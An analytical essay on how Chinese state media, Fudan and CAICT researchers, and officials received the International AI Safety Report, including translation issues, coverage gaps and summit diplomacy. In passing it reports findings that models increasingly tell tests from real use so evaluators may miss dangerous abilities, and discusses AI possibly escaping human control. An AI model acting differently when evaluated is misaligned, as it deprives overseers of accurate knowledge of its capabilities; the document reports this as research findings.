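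Policy researchers also treat AI safety and security as one subject. In the preface to its *人工智能安全治理研究报告（2025年）*, CAICT compares 人工智能安全 with "traditional" network security and data security and finds it harder to test and to defend. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI, renders 安全 as "safety/security" in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. Ding notes that the CAICT report's four authors include people affiliated with the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security. Ding highlights topics ranging from false answers by chatbots to black-market hacking tools and large amounts of low-quality AI content.

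安全 covers both safety and security, which arguably suits the Report, since English speakers would usually call two of its subjects, cyberattacks and biological weapons, security problems. A Chinese official could therefore reasonably file the Report with papers on cybersecurity. But when someone expresses support for 人工智能安全 without saying more, it is unclear whether they mean protection against hackers, control of online content, or keeping AI under human control.

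Xiao's argument loses a distinction when translated into Chinese. In English, Xiao writes that China and the United States are converging on the importance of "AI safety and security", while their distrust has begun to spread into "AI security". The first phrase refers to a shared concern about advanced AI, and the second to each country's suspicion of the other's products. The Chinese translation uses 人工智能安全 for both, so the two governments appear to be converging on the same issue that is dividing them.

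## How have Chinese state media covered the Report?

Chinese state media seem to have paid the Report very little attention. The only known article about it in a state outlet is an English-language China Daily piece of about 640 words from February 2026. Searches found no Chinese-language state media article about any edition, but they were far from complete.

### Three editions, one article

| Edition | Known state media articles | Searched without result | Still unchecked |
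|---|---|---|---|
| Interim edition, May 2024 | None | No outlet | All outlets |
| First full edition, January 2025 | None | Xinhua, Science and Technology Daily, Reference News | People's Daily, CGTN, Global Times, most of China Daily |
| Second full edition, February 2026 | China Daily, 14 February 2026: English, original reporting from Washington | Xinhua, Science and Technology Daily, Reference News | People's Daily, CGTN, Global Times, most of China Daily |

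There is no search result for the edition in the first row, so that row is not evidence that the edition went uncovered. The same is true of People's Daily, the international broadcaster CGTN and Global Times for all three editions.

Finding nothing in the other three outlets is slightly stronger evidence that they did not cover the Report. The searches used both titles on the first page of the British government's Chinese summary of Bengio's January 2025 edition, but they returned few mainland pages of any kind. They would also have missed an article that used the Fudan researchers' variant of the title. Finding nothing in Reference News is the most interesting result, because this Xinhua newspaper translates the foreign press for Chinese readers and is where a rewritten wire story about the Report would most naturally have appeared.

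### Publication on Chinese New Year's Day

The first full edition came out on 29 January 2025, Chinese New Year's Day. Chinese newsrooms work through the holiday, but probably with fewer staff, and many officials and scholars who might have commented were away.

Foreign news agencies reported China's involvement in the Report. An Associated Press story, carried by the insurance trade outlet Carrier Management (2025), described the Report as "backed by 30 countries including the U.S. and China" and as a rare case of cooperation between the two. Its first two paragraphs mention the Paris summit, the United States and China, but not Britain. Xinhua could have run most of this with little change, though the opening sentence, which warned of job losses, terrorism and AI "running amok", was less suitable for publication during a holiday.

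The same story mentioned DeepSeek, the Report's main competitor for attention. The Chinese start-up had surprised the world that week with a cheap chatbot, despite American controls on exports of advanced chips. Chinese editors found a domestic company's success a better story than a foreign list of dangers, and they kept returning to it. Global Times' *China eyes global cooperation at AI summit in Paris* credits DeepSeek with breaking the monopoly of a few large companies. China Daily's *AI needs global consensus on its governance* (2025), an editorial from the week of the summit, begins with ChatGPT and DeepSeek before it calls for governments to agree on an approach. As late as 20 February, CGTN's *DeepSeek shows how innovation can outpace raw computing power, says expert* (2025) briefly cited Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who argued that American chip restrictions had pushed Chinese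 companies to innovate.

The timing can only be part of the explanation. The 2026 edition came out on 3 February, two weeks before Lunar New Year, yet only one known article covered it, compared with none for the 2025 edition. If the holiday had been the main obstacle in 2025, the 2026 edition should have received much more coverage. But the difference of one article is tiny and could easily be an accident of searching, since so many outlets haven't been checked.

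### A China Daily column that is not about the Report

On 6 February 2025, eight days after the Report's launch, China Daily published *China shaping AI governance mechanism* (Liang, 2025), an opinion column of about 800 words. Liang Zheng is an associate dean of Tsinghua University's Institute of Artificial Intelligence International Governance, which reposted only the column's web address on its English website, without the title or text, next to an item on the Paris summit. The column is easy to mistake for a reaction to the Report because of its date, the newspaper that published it and the item beside it on the institute's website.

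Chinese state media have not covered the Report. Liang's English text does not mention it. Another Tsinghua website posted that text a week later with a Chinese summary, *梁正:中国正在塑造人工智能治理机制* (2025), which does not mention the Report either.

Liang's column is about institutions. As signs of growing consensus, it lists the British and South Korean summits, the AI safety institutes of five countries and a UN advisory body, but not the scientific assessment that came out of the first summit. Liang writes that Western countries have formed "exclusive circles" for ideological reasons, that developing countries lack infrastructure and talent, and that governments compete to set the rules. To address these problems, Liang proposes a forum within the UN framework, with China's own initiatives as a model.

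Liang does not identify the "exclusive circles", so the phrase is not enough to count the column as an attack on the Report. Liang almost certainly does not mean Bletchley, since China attended and Liang has just cited it as evidence of consensus. The network of safety institutes is more likely, because it had met without China two months earlier, although Liang also counts the institutes themselves as progress.

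Liang probably knew about the Report, because its senior advisers Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang also work at Tsinghua. The omission may therefore have been deliberate. But the column was meant to explain China's contribution to foreign readers, and a report with a Canadian chair and a British secretariat would not have helped much with that. China Daily printed the usual notice that the views were not necessarily its own.

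### China Daily at a Washington seminar

The one article that covers the Report, *Experts examine AI's potential risks* (Xu, 2026), is original reporting from Washington. It describes a seminar that the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, held on 10 February 2026, a week after the Report's release. Most of its quotations come from two of the Report's writers, Stephen Clare and Stephen Casper.

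Xu treats the Report as international, calling it a "comprehensive global assessment" and tracing its history to the Bletchley Declaration and its signatories, "including China and the US". Xu mentions Britain only as the place where the summit met and leaves out the British government's role. That role is clear from the contributors' pages at the front of the edition by Bengio and colleagues, so a reporter who wanted to present the Report as a British product could easily have found evidence for it.

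Xu makes the Report sound more intergovernmental than it is by describing over 100 experts as "nominated or supported by" more than 30 countries and international organisations. Those countries and organisations nominated only the Expert Advisory Panel. A similar mistake had already appeared outside China. *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025), published by Mila, the institute Bengio founded, described the previous edition's whole team of 96 experts as "nominated by 30 countries, the UN, EU, and OECD".

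Xu writes in the second paragraph that the Report and the seminar both highlighted an "urgent need for stronger international coordination". That is a policy position, and the Report avoids taking policy positions, as Xu notes near the end. In the Report's opening pages, mainly ministers discuss cooperation. The British minister's foreword mentions it in the title, and the Indian minister calls it essential. The executive summary begins with an "evidence dilemma": governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Xu does quote a sentence from the Report about harms that cross borders, which supports the case for coordination but does not call for it.

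Xu quotes Bengio word for word as finding the pace of progress daunting but coming away "hopeful". Xu does not say that the quotation comes from Bengio's foreword, and because it appears among so many remarks from the seminar, readers could think Bengio said it there.

### The passages on China

About a seventh of the article is about China. Citing the Report, Xu writes that China accounted for 24.2 percent of notable AI models in 2024, and that Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, had in some cases narrowed the gap with the best closed models to less than a year. Xu gives no chapter or page for these claims and does not explain what makes a model notable. Xu also does not say which countries produced the rest of the notable models, so readers cannot tell how far China was from first place.

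The article next covers China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, under its only subheading, "Framework highlighted". According to Xu, the framework "was highlighted for providing structured guidance", along with voluntary commitments by 17 Chinese companies. It is unclear from this sentence whether the Report or someone at the seminar highlighted the framework, and whether they were praising it or simply describing it. Because the previous paragraph begins "According to the report", most readers will assume that the Report singled out China's framework for approval.

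Shortly before this, Xu quotes a warning from the Report that open-weight models "cannot be recalled once released" and that users can remove their safeguards more easily. Casper adds that the main bottlenecks for open models include risk management and governance. The Chinese models that Xu then names, from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot AI, are all open-weight. China Daily printed the warning, which a more defensive newspaper might have cut, but Xu presents it as a general problem and never connects it to these models.

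### What the article left out

The Report lists seven notable developments since the 2025 edition, and China Daily reported hardly any of them. Three are better performance in mathematics and coding, new training techniques, and fast but uneven adoption. Another three are warnings. Several companies added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Criminals and "state-associated groups" were using AI in cyberattacks. Models had also become better at telling tests from real use, so testers could miss dangerous abilities. The seventh is that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. The closest Xu's article comes to this is its mention of the 17 Chinese companies.

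The article also leaves out the Report's three categories of risk and does not mention loss of control.

Xu was covering a seminar, and the speakers Xu quotes talked about evidence and technical safeguards. This is a simpler explanation for the article's omissions than political caution. A state newspaper might well prefer to avoid the subject of state-associated hackers, but that would not explain why the article also leaves out biological weapons or loss of control, which Chinese officials had been raising since 2023.

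The article even leaves out points that would have suited China's usual diplomatic themes. Xu mentions that China was among those nominating or supporting experts but names no Chinese contributor. The article also doesn't mention the summit in India later that month, where the Report was due to be presented, or the developing countries whose needs the Indian minister raised in the foreword. An official drafting a statement of China's position would be unlikely to leave these out. The article looks more like ordinary reporting from a Washington correspondent, with two paragraphs about China for which the editors wrote a subheading.

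### How Chinese media treated four Western essays

There is better evidence on how Chinese-language media handle other Western writing about AI risk. A fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI collected 61 mainland Chinese sources on four essays for *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (AI Frontiers, 2026). "Situational Awareness", by Leopold Aschenbrenner, argues for an American AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. "Superintelligence Strategy", by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that states deter each other from building superintelligence. "AI 2027", by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, is a scenario of an AI race between the United States and China. "The Adolescence of Technology", by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, discusses the main dangers of powerful AI and the defences against them.

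| Essay | Chinese articles | Likely readership | State-affiliated coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness | 13 | Hundreds of thousands | None reported |
| Superintelligence Strategy | 6 | Hundreds of thousands | A state-backed think tank |
| AI 2027 | Over 20 | Over 1 million | The Paper |
| The Adolescence of Technology | Over 20 | Over 1 million | The Paper |

The fellow found that 85 percent of the sources took no position on the essay they discussed. AI Frontiers describes the overall pattern as "serious, sympathetic engagement", which is slightly stronger than the 85 percent figure supports, since a neutral summary need not be sympathetic. Still, the coverage was not hostile. The WeChat account AI Era called Amodei "gentle and elegant", even though he campaigns for chip controls against China and describes the Communist Party as a threat.

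Chinese editors were much more careful with what the essays said about China. Competition between the United States and China is central to all four, but only 43 percent of the sources mentioned it. The share was 60 percent for "AI 2027", whose plot depends on that competition, and 18 percent for Amodei's essay. Wall Street News, a Chinese financial outlet, translated nearly all of Amodei's text but dropped the paragraph that singles out the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). A headhunting firm's translation replaced "CCP" with "large state entities". The fellow attributes these changes mostly to individual editors and writers, because the originals are freely available in China and some outlets discussed the passages openly.

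Little of this coverage came from state media. The Paper, a state-owned outlet, covered two of the essays, and the fellow found no other state media coverage. A broader definition would also count 21st Century Business Herald, which the fellow groups with the major tech and financial outlets but which belongs to a newspaper group under the Guangdong party committee. Xinhua and People's Daily do not appear in the study at all, even for essays that probably reached over a million Chinese readers. If they pass over texts that popular, their apparent silence on the Report is weak evidence that officials object to it.

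The study did not cover the Report, so applying its other findings to the Report would be risky. The fellow started from articles that discussed the essays, so the sample cannot show how many outlets saw an essay and ignored it. AI Frontiers does not give search terms or rules for deciding what counted as neutral. The essays also have bold predictions, well-known authors and, in one case, a plot, while the Report is a long synthesis by a large team that explains at length what researchers don't know. The sample had only six articles on "Superintelligence Strategy", the essay most concerned with policy between states.

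The Report should be easier for Chinese editors to handle in one way, because it does not cast China as an adversary. Commercial outlets removed mentions of China from essays that treated it as a threat. The Report treats China as a participant, and China Daily gave the country prominence in its coverage. In both cases, readers saw little that reflected badly on China, but with only one article on the Report to go by, this pattern is a guess.

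The study also suggests that Chinese coverage of the Report is most likely to be on AI-focused WeChat accounts. The fellow rates these as the best of the sources, and two of them, AI Era and Synced, have millions of followers each. The fellow cites research by Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI regulation, on how academics, journalists and company researchers pick up ideas from foreign debates and bring them into rule-making. If Sheehan is right, the Report could reach Chinese regulators without appearing in People's Daily.

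### Foreign readers and Chinese readers

Xu's article and Liang's column both appeared in English, in a newspaper that China publishes mainly for foreigners. Xu's article is therefore evidence of how a state outlet presented the Report abroad, as a global project in which China has a respectable place. No Chinese version of the article is known. There is also no known state media article about the Report for readers in China, so there is no basis for judging how state media presented it to them.

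Chinese outlets can cover the same subject differently in Chinese and English. Xinhua reported on the UN Scientific Panel's preliminary report in both languages. Its English story, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), quotes Bengio, who also co-chairs that panel, but its Chinese story, *联合国报告呼吁尽快完善人工智能治理* (2026), does not name him. Two weeks later, Xinhua's Chinese roundup on AI governance, *综述丨全球亟须加快完善人工智能治理体系* (2026), cited the UN panel's report twice but did not cite the International AI Safety Report.

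The Chinese-language press does not exclude sources just because they are British. In August 2026, Guangming Daily reporter Cao Yuanlong (曹 (2026), in *当AI开始“越界”，国际社会如何扎紧安全藩篱*) reported test results from Britain's AI Security Institute, which houses the Report's secretariat, and credited the institute by name.

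## How have Chinese policy institutes and experts used the Report?

Chinese researchers have summarised the Report, taken evidence from it, praised it as an example of cooperation and criticised its method. Most known examples come from Fudan University in Shanghai. The example with the closest ties to the government is one approving sentence in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), which Zeng, Wang and colleagues wrote for the World Internet Conference, the forum that China's internet regulator organises. There is no clear case of a Chinese institute using the Report as a model for its own assessment.

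The main criticism is philosophical. *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* (Yang Qingfeng and colleagues, 2026), a Fudan study of ethics in an age of superintelligence, argues that the Report's approach to risk will fail once AI far surpasses people. The study does not criticise the Report for being British or Western, although its notes list Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology as the publisher.

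| Use of the Report | Example | Authors' tie to government |
|---|---|---|
| Summary for Chinese readers | Fudan commentary, 24 February 2026 | Public university |
| Evidence for a claim about risk | Fudan governance survey, 17 July 2026 | Public university |
| Example of international cooperation | World Internet Conference study, November 2025; Fudan governance survey | Forum organised by the internet regulator; public university |
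| Model for a Chinese assessment | No clear example | |
| Object of criticism | Fudan superintelligence study, July 2026 | Public university |
| Not established | CAICT safety study, November 2025 | Research institute under the industry ministry |

### Fudan's summary and survey

Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance published its commentary three weeks after the 2026 edition came out. The English page has only the title and two short paragraphs, with a link to the full article in Chinese on WeChat. In those paragraphs, Liu and Yuan ask whether the world has become safer since the previous edition or faces a more complex situation. They leave the answer to the full article, so it is unclear from the English page whether they drew any lessons for China.

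Liu and Yuan's opening presents the Report as an international work and does not mention Britain. They write that more than 100 experts "from over 30 countries and international organizations" compiled it. Like China Daily, they wrongly attribute all the experts to these countries and organizations, which nominated only the Expert Advisory Panel.

The centre released its much longer survey of AI governance at the World AI Conference on 17 July 2026, the day of Xi's keynote there. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance announced that Yao Xu, the centre's secretary-general, led the work. Yuan was also on the team, which may be why the survey's Chinese text describes the Report's experts in almost the same words as the commentary.

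In a passage about how AI might escape human control, the survey by Yao Xu and colleagues takes three points from the 2026 edition. AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, succeed 80 percent of the time at software tasks that take a human programmer about 30 minutes. The complexity of the tasks they can handle doubles every seven months. Because agents act on their own, people have less chance to step in before a failure does damage.

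Yao Xu and colleagues then go beyond this evidence, writing that if AI gained general abilities across fields and could improve itself, people might no longer be able to understand or control it. The figures on programming make fast progress more believable, but they do not show that AI will acquire those abilities. The Report's chapter on loss of control would have been a more natural source for the argument.

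The figures were also out of date. The survey says agents can at present do tasks that take 30 minutes, but that was the figure in February. If the length of tasks doubles every seven months, it would have reached about 49 minutes by July (30 × 2^(5/7)).

The Report is one of many foreign sources in the survey. On AI and biological weapons, which the Report also covers, the survey relies on three American organisations: the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the Center for AI Safety. The first half of the survey names Stanford's AI Index three times and the Report twice. The survey evidently treats the Report as credible, but not as the standard reference on its own subjects.

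The survey's other mention of the Report is more complimentary. The English edition, *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (2026), calls the release of the January 2025 edition of the Report a "landmark development" in scientific cooperation. It contrasts scientists' continued cooperation with politicians' loss of interest. Just before this passage, it argues that Western governments were playing down safety, citing the Paris and India summits and the new names of the British and American safety institutes.

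The paper also explains why this could be useful to governments. Shared tests, risk frameworks and incident reporting systems could reduce disagreements about how dangerous AI is, and offer "a politically lower-sensitivity entry point for international cooperation". That is a good argument for the Report from a Chinese point of view, since officials who disagree about export controls can still discuss test results. But the paper doesn't call on Beijing to adopt the Report or support future editions. For next steps, it recommends the UN as the main channel, along with unofficial dialogues among academics, which it compares to a pressure-relief valve for times when official talks stall.

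### One sentence for the World Internet Conference

The World Internet Conference study has 39 pages and 123 notes, and it names the Report once. Zeng and colleagues include it among "forward-looking efforts" to deal with major global risks, alongside UN talks on autonomous weapons and the agreement between the leaders of China and the United States to keep nuclear weapons under human control. Their note gives the Report's British serial number and a link to the British government's website, but they still present the Report as international, as authors at Fudan did.

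The sentence describes the Report as helping scientists to assess "AGI and related frontier technologies", although the Report is about general-purpose AI. Zeng Yi has sat on the Expert Advisory Panel since the interim edition and must know the difference. The most likely explanation is a mistranslation of 通用人工智能, which can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI.

In the next paragraph, Zeng and colleagues complain that few countries take part in "international joint assessments of frontier risks". Although they have just described the Report as a joint assessment, they are more likely to be criticising the joint testing by the network of AI safety institutes, which they also cite and which China had not joined. This is because they go on to specify shared standards and testing for dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, which they say only a limited number of countries are exploring.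 They want a testing system in which every country can take part.

The study also leaves the Report out of two other places where it would have fitted. Its list of what the AI summits had produced includes the Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul ministerial statement, companies' safety commitments and the Paris statement, but not the Report, which governments launched at Bletchley. A passage on academics' efforts names the International Dialogues on AI Safety and a statement by the Center for AI Safety, but not the Report. The study gives the Report little publicity even though the study's co-leader is China's nominee to the Report's panel.

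The study takes other institutions, not the Report, as its models. It compares global systems for nuclear safety, climate change, trade, public health, and aviation and shipping. It treats the IPCC as a blueprint for assessing risks scientifically when much is uncertain, and proposes that the UN Scientific Panel guide and coordinate the work on AI. The study favors a platform with a mandate from the UN General Assembly and, eventually, obligations on member states. The Report has neither, which is probably why the study passes over it.

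Some Chinese work classifies risks in a similar way to the Report. Examples include Xiao Qian's article in *Foreign Policy* and Concordia AI's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which, according to Yang and colleagues, uses four categories: misuse, loss of control, accidents and systemic risks. These similarities are weak evidence that one document was modelled on another. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI is also one of the Report's writers, so ideas could have passed in either direction.

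The conference study has closer ties to the state than the Fudan work. Its contributors include staff from CAICT, the China Internet Network Information Center, and the online arms of People's Daily and the state broadcaster CCTV. Concordia AI suggests that the study could shape the internet regulator's views on AI safety. But it also notes that official accounts of the conference's opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI, and concludes that experts rather than political leaders were driving the discussion of frontier risks there. The writing group came largely from institutions where Zeng works, so the study's approving sentence about the Report may reflect Zeng's involvement more than any official view.

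### CAICT's ranking of risks

Two CAICT researchers, Guo Sumin and Hu Naying, contributed to the World Internet Conference study, so some people at the institute could easily have known about the Report. It is still unclear whether CAICT cited the Report in its own 58-page safety study. Concordia AI says that study was released on 24 November 2025, but its title page is dated January 2026. On either date, CAICT could have used only the Report's earlier editions and Key Updates.

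Neither Concordia AI's summary of the CAICT study nor Jeffrey Ding's, in ChinAI, mentions a citation of the Report. Concordia AI would have had a reason to point one out, but both summaries are selective and could have missed a footnote. If CAICT did leave the Report out, the omission would be more significant than a similar one in a diplomatic declaration, because CAICT's researchers use foreign work freely. Ding found references in the study to a German research centre's paper on jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards) and to an international security project's list of ten vulnerabilities in language models.

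CAICT gives loss of control and self-awareness in AGI medium-to-low priority, but this does not necessarily mean it rejects the Report. The institute sets priorities by the severity of the harm, its likelihood, and the maturity of the technology behind it. It considers the potential harm from loss of control and self-awareness very severe, but unlikely in the near term and dependent on immature technology. It still recommends long-term monitoring and technical preparation. Leaks of data from chatbots in some industries get medium priority because they are likely and the technology is mature, even though the harm is relatively low.

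This ranking is compatible with evidence in the Report. The interim edition recorded wide agreement that the systems of 2024 lacked the capabilities to pose a loss-of-control risk, and the Report leaves it to governments to set priorities. But CAICT's formula puts future dangers at a disadvantage. An immature technology is usually also unlikely to cause harm soon, so the second and third criteria partly count the same thing twice.

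The study's contents are better evidence that CAICT did not use the Report as a template. Concordia AI found no discussion of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks in the study and called this surprising, because CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had publicly stressed their importance. Biological weapons are one of the Report's main examples of malicious use, so anyone following its structure would have had to leave them out deliberately.

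CAICT also had its own evidence on cyberattacks, another of the Report's subjects. It tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu) and rated nine as medium risk and two as high risk. When non-experts described what they wanted in words, they obtained working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts. These results are more useful to a Chinese regulator than an international summary is, because they concern models that Chinese companies make.

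Chinese institutes may also have less use for the Report because their safety tests have a different focus. According to Concordia AI, CAICT observed that foreign safety tests tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests concentrate on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values. As a global synthesis, the Report offers little help with testing that compliance.

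### A philosophical objection

Yang and colleagues call the Report and the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* the two best-known studies of AI risk. They argue that both follow an old method, which they summarise as "identify, quantify, govern". Researchers name the types of risk, then set measurable thresholds, and finally control each risk with rules and technical measures.

In their view, this method depends on three assumptions: AI develops smoothly from narrow systems to superintelligence, its abilities and dangers can be sorted into levels, and it remains a tool. They think none of these would hold for superintelligence, because it would become an actor in its own right. Risks would then arise gradually from people's relations with AI and have no clear boundaries. Nobody could estimate their probability reliably, because AI would develop unexpected behaviour and people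 would come to depend on it in unpredictable ways. Comparing the consequences would also be hard, since AI would change the judgement and desires of the people comparing them.

Yang and colleagues call the result "spherical risk" (球状风险), a term based on the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk's idea that people are formed by the spaces they share with others, from intimate "bubbles" to whole nations. Their main example is Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old American who, in their account, became emotionally attached to Google's Gemini chatbot in August 2025 and died by suicide two months later. His father sued Google. They argue that the relationship itself had become dangerous, so neither a technical fault nor the user's psychology fully explains the death.

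The example fits their theory of relationships better than their argument about superintelligence, because Gavalas was using an existing commercial chatbot. Researchers can study how often people form such attachments, which chatbot features encourage them and which safeguards help. The case justifies paying more attention to emotional dependence, but not giving up on identifying and measuring risks.

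The study also misdescribes the Report. Yang and colleagues say that it deals with the risks of AGI, but it covers general-purpose AI, including systems already in use. The British government's first Chinese summary made this confusion easy, though Yang and colleagues cite the English 2026 edition. They also say that the Report concentrates on models producing plausible but false information, which may lead to malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. But malicious use often depends on a model being right. For example, a criminal who asks for attack code needs code that works.

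"Identify, quantify, govern" is a poor description of the Report, which identifies risks but recommends no policies. Its executive summary stresses how hard it is to act when evidence is incomplete. The label suits Concordia AI's framework better, because that framework sets "yellow lines" and "red lines" for dangerous capabilities. Yang and colleagues criticise the framework and the EU's AI Act for the same reason as the Report, so they treat a Chinese organisation's work no more favourably than a European law or a report with a British secretariat.

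They propose a set of "contracts" between people and intelligent machines, which an "ethicist AI" would help to draw up. Software would monitor for ethical friction and suspend a conflict until people had discussed and settled it. They present this idea as a response to "Scientist AI", a proposal by Bengio, the Report's chair. Although they disagree with him, they call his proposal the best-known technical answer to catastrophic risk.

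Duan Weiwen of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and Liu Yongmou of Renmin University advised the Fudan study and also contributed to the study for the World Internet Conference. Neither role shows what they personally think of the Report, so this evidence is not enough to divide Chinese experts into supporters and critics of it.

### The question of representation

Chinese authors could argue that the Report is unrepresentative. Zeng and colleagues cite a count of participation in seven major AI governance initiatives, which found that only seven of the UN's 193 member states had taken part in all of them and 118 had taken part in none. They also criticise rules made by "small cliques" of countries. The 29 countries that nominated experts for the Report's 2026 edition make up about 15 percent of the UN's membership.

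Zeng and colleagues do not apply this criticism to the Report, and it is unclear whether other Chinese authors do. Bengio and colleagues could partly answer it by pointing to the list of nominating countries and organisations, which shows that participation extends well beyond Britain and its allies. The list is a weaker answer to a complaint about control, because the nominees only comment on drafts.

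It is less clear what prominent individuals have told Chinese audiences about the Report. Evidence of how Bengio was received in Shanghai in July 2026 could change this assessment, as could remarks on the Report by Zeng, Andrew Yao, the governance scholar Xue Lan or the former diplomat Fu Ying. Such people may matter more than their institutions' formal rank suggests. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the creation of CnAISDA as a pivotal moment for China's governance of frontier AI.

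Bengio also has extensive contact with Chinese scientists outside the Report. He, Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang met at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026 for the fifth of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. According to Tsinghua AIR, the institute Zhang founded, the participants signed a statement warning that people with limited technical skills could acquire some state-level cyberattack methods within a year, and urged countries to cooperate against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse. The Report's terms do not allow it to make such policy appeals, so Chinese scientists who want governments to act have a reason to use the dialogues instead.

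## What changed around the Paris summit of February 2025?

Around the time of the Paris summit, China took a bigger part in international talks on AI safety, but its officials treated the Report much as before. China sent a vice premier to Paris, after sending a vice minister to Bletchley, and signed a statement that Britain and the United States refused to sign. Leading Chinese institutions also used the summit to launch a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. No serving Chinese official is known to have mentioned the Report by name in Paris or at the next summit, in Delhi. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, mentioned it on a panel with Bengio.

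| Occasion | Chinese speaker | Main request | Named the Report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 1 November 2023 | Wu Zhaohui, vice minister | More representation for developing countries | Governments agreed to produce it a day later |
| Davos, 21 January 2025 | Ding Xuexiang, executive vice premier | A central role for the UN | Not in the published summary |
| Paris panel, 10 February 2025 | Fu Ying, former vice minister | Cooperation between China and the United States | Yes |
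| Paris summit, February 2025 | Zhang Guoqing, vice premier | AI for good, with wider benefits | Not in the published summary |
| CnAISDA launch, 11 February 2025 | Xue Lan and Andrew Yao, Tsinghua professors | Dialogue with foreign safety institutes | Not in the published summary |
| Delhi summit, 19 February 2026 | Chen Jiachang, vice minister | Support for AI in developing countries | Not in the published summary |

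### Bletchley and Davos

Xinhua reported that the Chinese delegation at Bletchley promoted the Global AI Governance Initiative, then about two weeks old, and offered to help form an "international mechanism with universal participation". The summit, with 28 countries, was far from universal, although the delegation called it an important platform for dialogue.

By January 2025 the warnings were stronger and came from more senior officials. Ding Xuexiang is one of China's seven top leaders and its most senior official for science and technology. On 21 January, eight days before the first full edition of the Report came out, he told the World Economic Forum in Davos that unchecked competition in AI was a "gray rhino", a likely danger that people neglect. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*, he compared safety to the brakes that let a driver accelerate with confidence. He also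 praised the UN's role in governing nuclear and biological risks, wanted it to be similarly central to governing AI, and warned against letting the technology become a "game for the rich".

Concordia AI sees the speech as a sign of growing concern, because top officials rarely call a specific risk a gray rhino. When they used the term in finance, government action tended to accompany it. Ding could have cited the Report's interim edition, but Concordia AI's summary mentions no citation. Before Paris, a top Chinese leader was already talking seriously about AI risk and wanted the UN to deal with it, apparently without being influenced by the Report.

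### Zhang Guoqing's speech and the Paris statement

In the foreword to Bengio's January edition, a British and a French minister wrote that the report "lays the foundation for important discussions" at the Paris summit. Chinese Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing attended the summit as Xi Jinping's special representative at the host's invitation, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (*President Xi Jinping's Special Representative and Vice Premier of the State Council*, 2025).

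Zhang said that China had always taken part in AI governance "with a highly responsible attitude", and presented Xi's 2023 Initiative as its contribution. He called on other countries to develop AI for good, innovate together, share the benefits and improve global governance. Xinhua's *China willing to promote AI development with other countries* (2025) does not mention the Report. The article is a summary, so it may have left out a passing reference, but it did include Zhang's invitation to a developers' conference in Shanghai.

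Concordia AI calls Zhang's attendance a significant step up from Bletchley. Zhang may have attended partly for the sake of relations with France. He also met President Macron to discuss them, and Macron thanked Xi for sending a special representative. A vice premier's visit to Paris shows interest in France and in AI diplomacy, but it is only indirect evidence of interest in AI safety.

China signed the summit's final statement, along with 57 other countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). The signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits for their role in international cooperation on AI safety, reaffirmed their commitment to the planned UN Scientific Panel, and wanted to avoid duplicating existing work, but they did not name the Report.

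Little can be inferred about China in particular from this omission, because 24 of the 30 countries that had nominated advisers to the January edition signed the statement, including France, whose minister had co-written that edition's foreword. The statement did suit China in other ways, since it backed the UN panel and listed China's own World AI Conference among the next "AI milestones".

Britain sponsored the Report, so its refusal to sign an agreement that China accepted gave Chinese commentators an opportunity to attack the Report. Gong (2025) came close to doing so in *AI an Inclusive Tool for Global Development*, a comment in Science and Technology Daily. Gong quoted a British critic who thought the refusal could undercut the country's credibility on safe AI, then argued against treating AI as "a tool of unilateralism", but never mentioned the Report. Cao (2025), in *China pursues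 AI to benefit all*, used the American absence to promote China's 2023 Initiative, reporting a view that the Initiative had become more relevant.

### Fu Ying on a panel with Bengio

Fu Ying, a former Chinese ambassador to the UK, now leads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). On 10 February, she and Bengio spoke at a side event hosted by the Tony Blair Institute. According to the English text in CISS's *傅莹在巴黎AI行动峰会期间谈AI安全与治理* (2025), she said the Report had "received much attention in China". She found its sentence about how the decisions of societies and governments would determine which path people take "particularly thought provoking". She repeated both remarks in the South China Morning Post article *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* (Fu, 2025).

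The Chinese text on the same CISS page is slightly less emphatic: the Report "has received attention in China" (在中国受到关注), without the English version's "much". Neither version identifies who was paying attention. The Chinese text uses 中方 ("the Chinese side"), the usual diplomatic term for China's official position, when discussing the Bletchley Declaration, but not when describing interest in the Report. Fu's remark is therefore decent evidence that Chinese specialists were reading the Report, but much weaker evidence that the government had welcomed it.

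Fu also teased Bengio, which CISS left out. BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel* reports that she thanked him for the "very, very long" document, adding that the Chinese translation came to about 400 pages and that she had not finished it. The British government published its Chinese summary only eight days later, and no summary would be that long, so someone must have translated the whole Report within two weeks of its release, perhaps by machine and for private use. No published copy is known, and Fu's joke is the only sign that a full Chinese version of any edition has existed.

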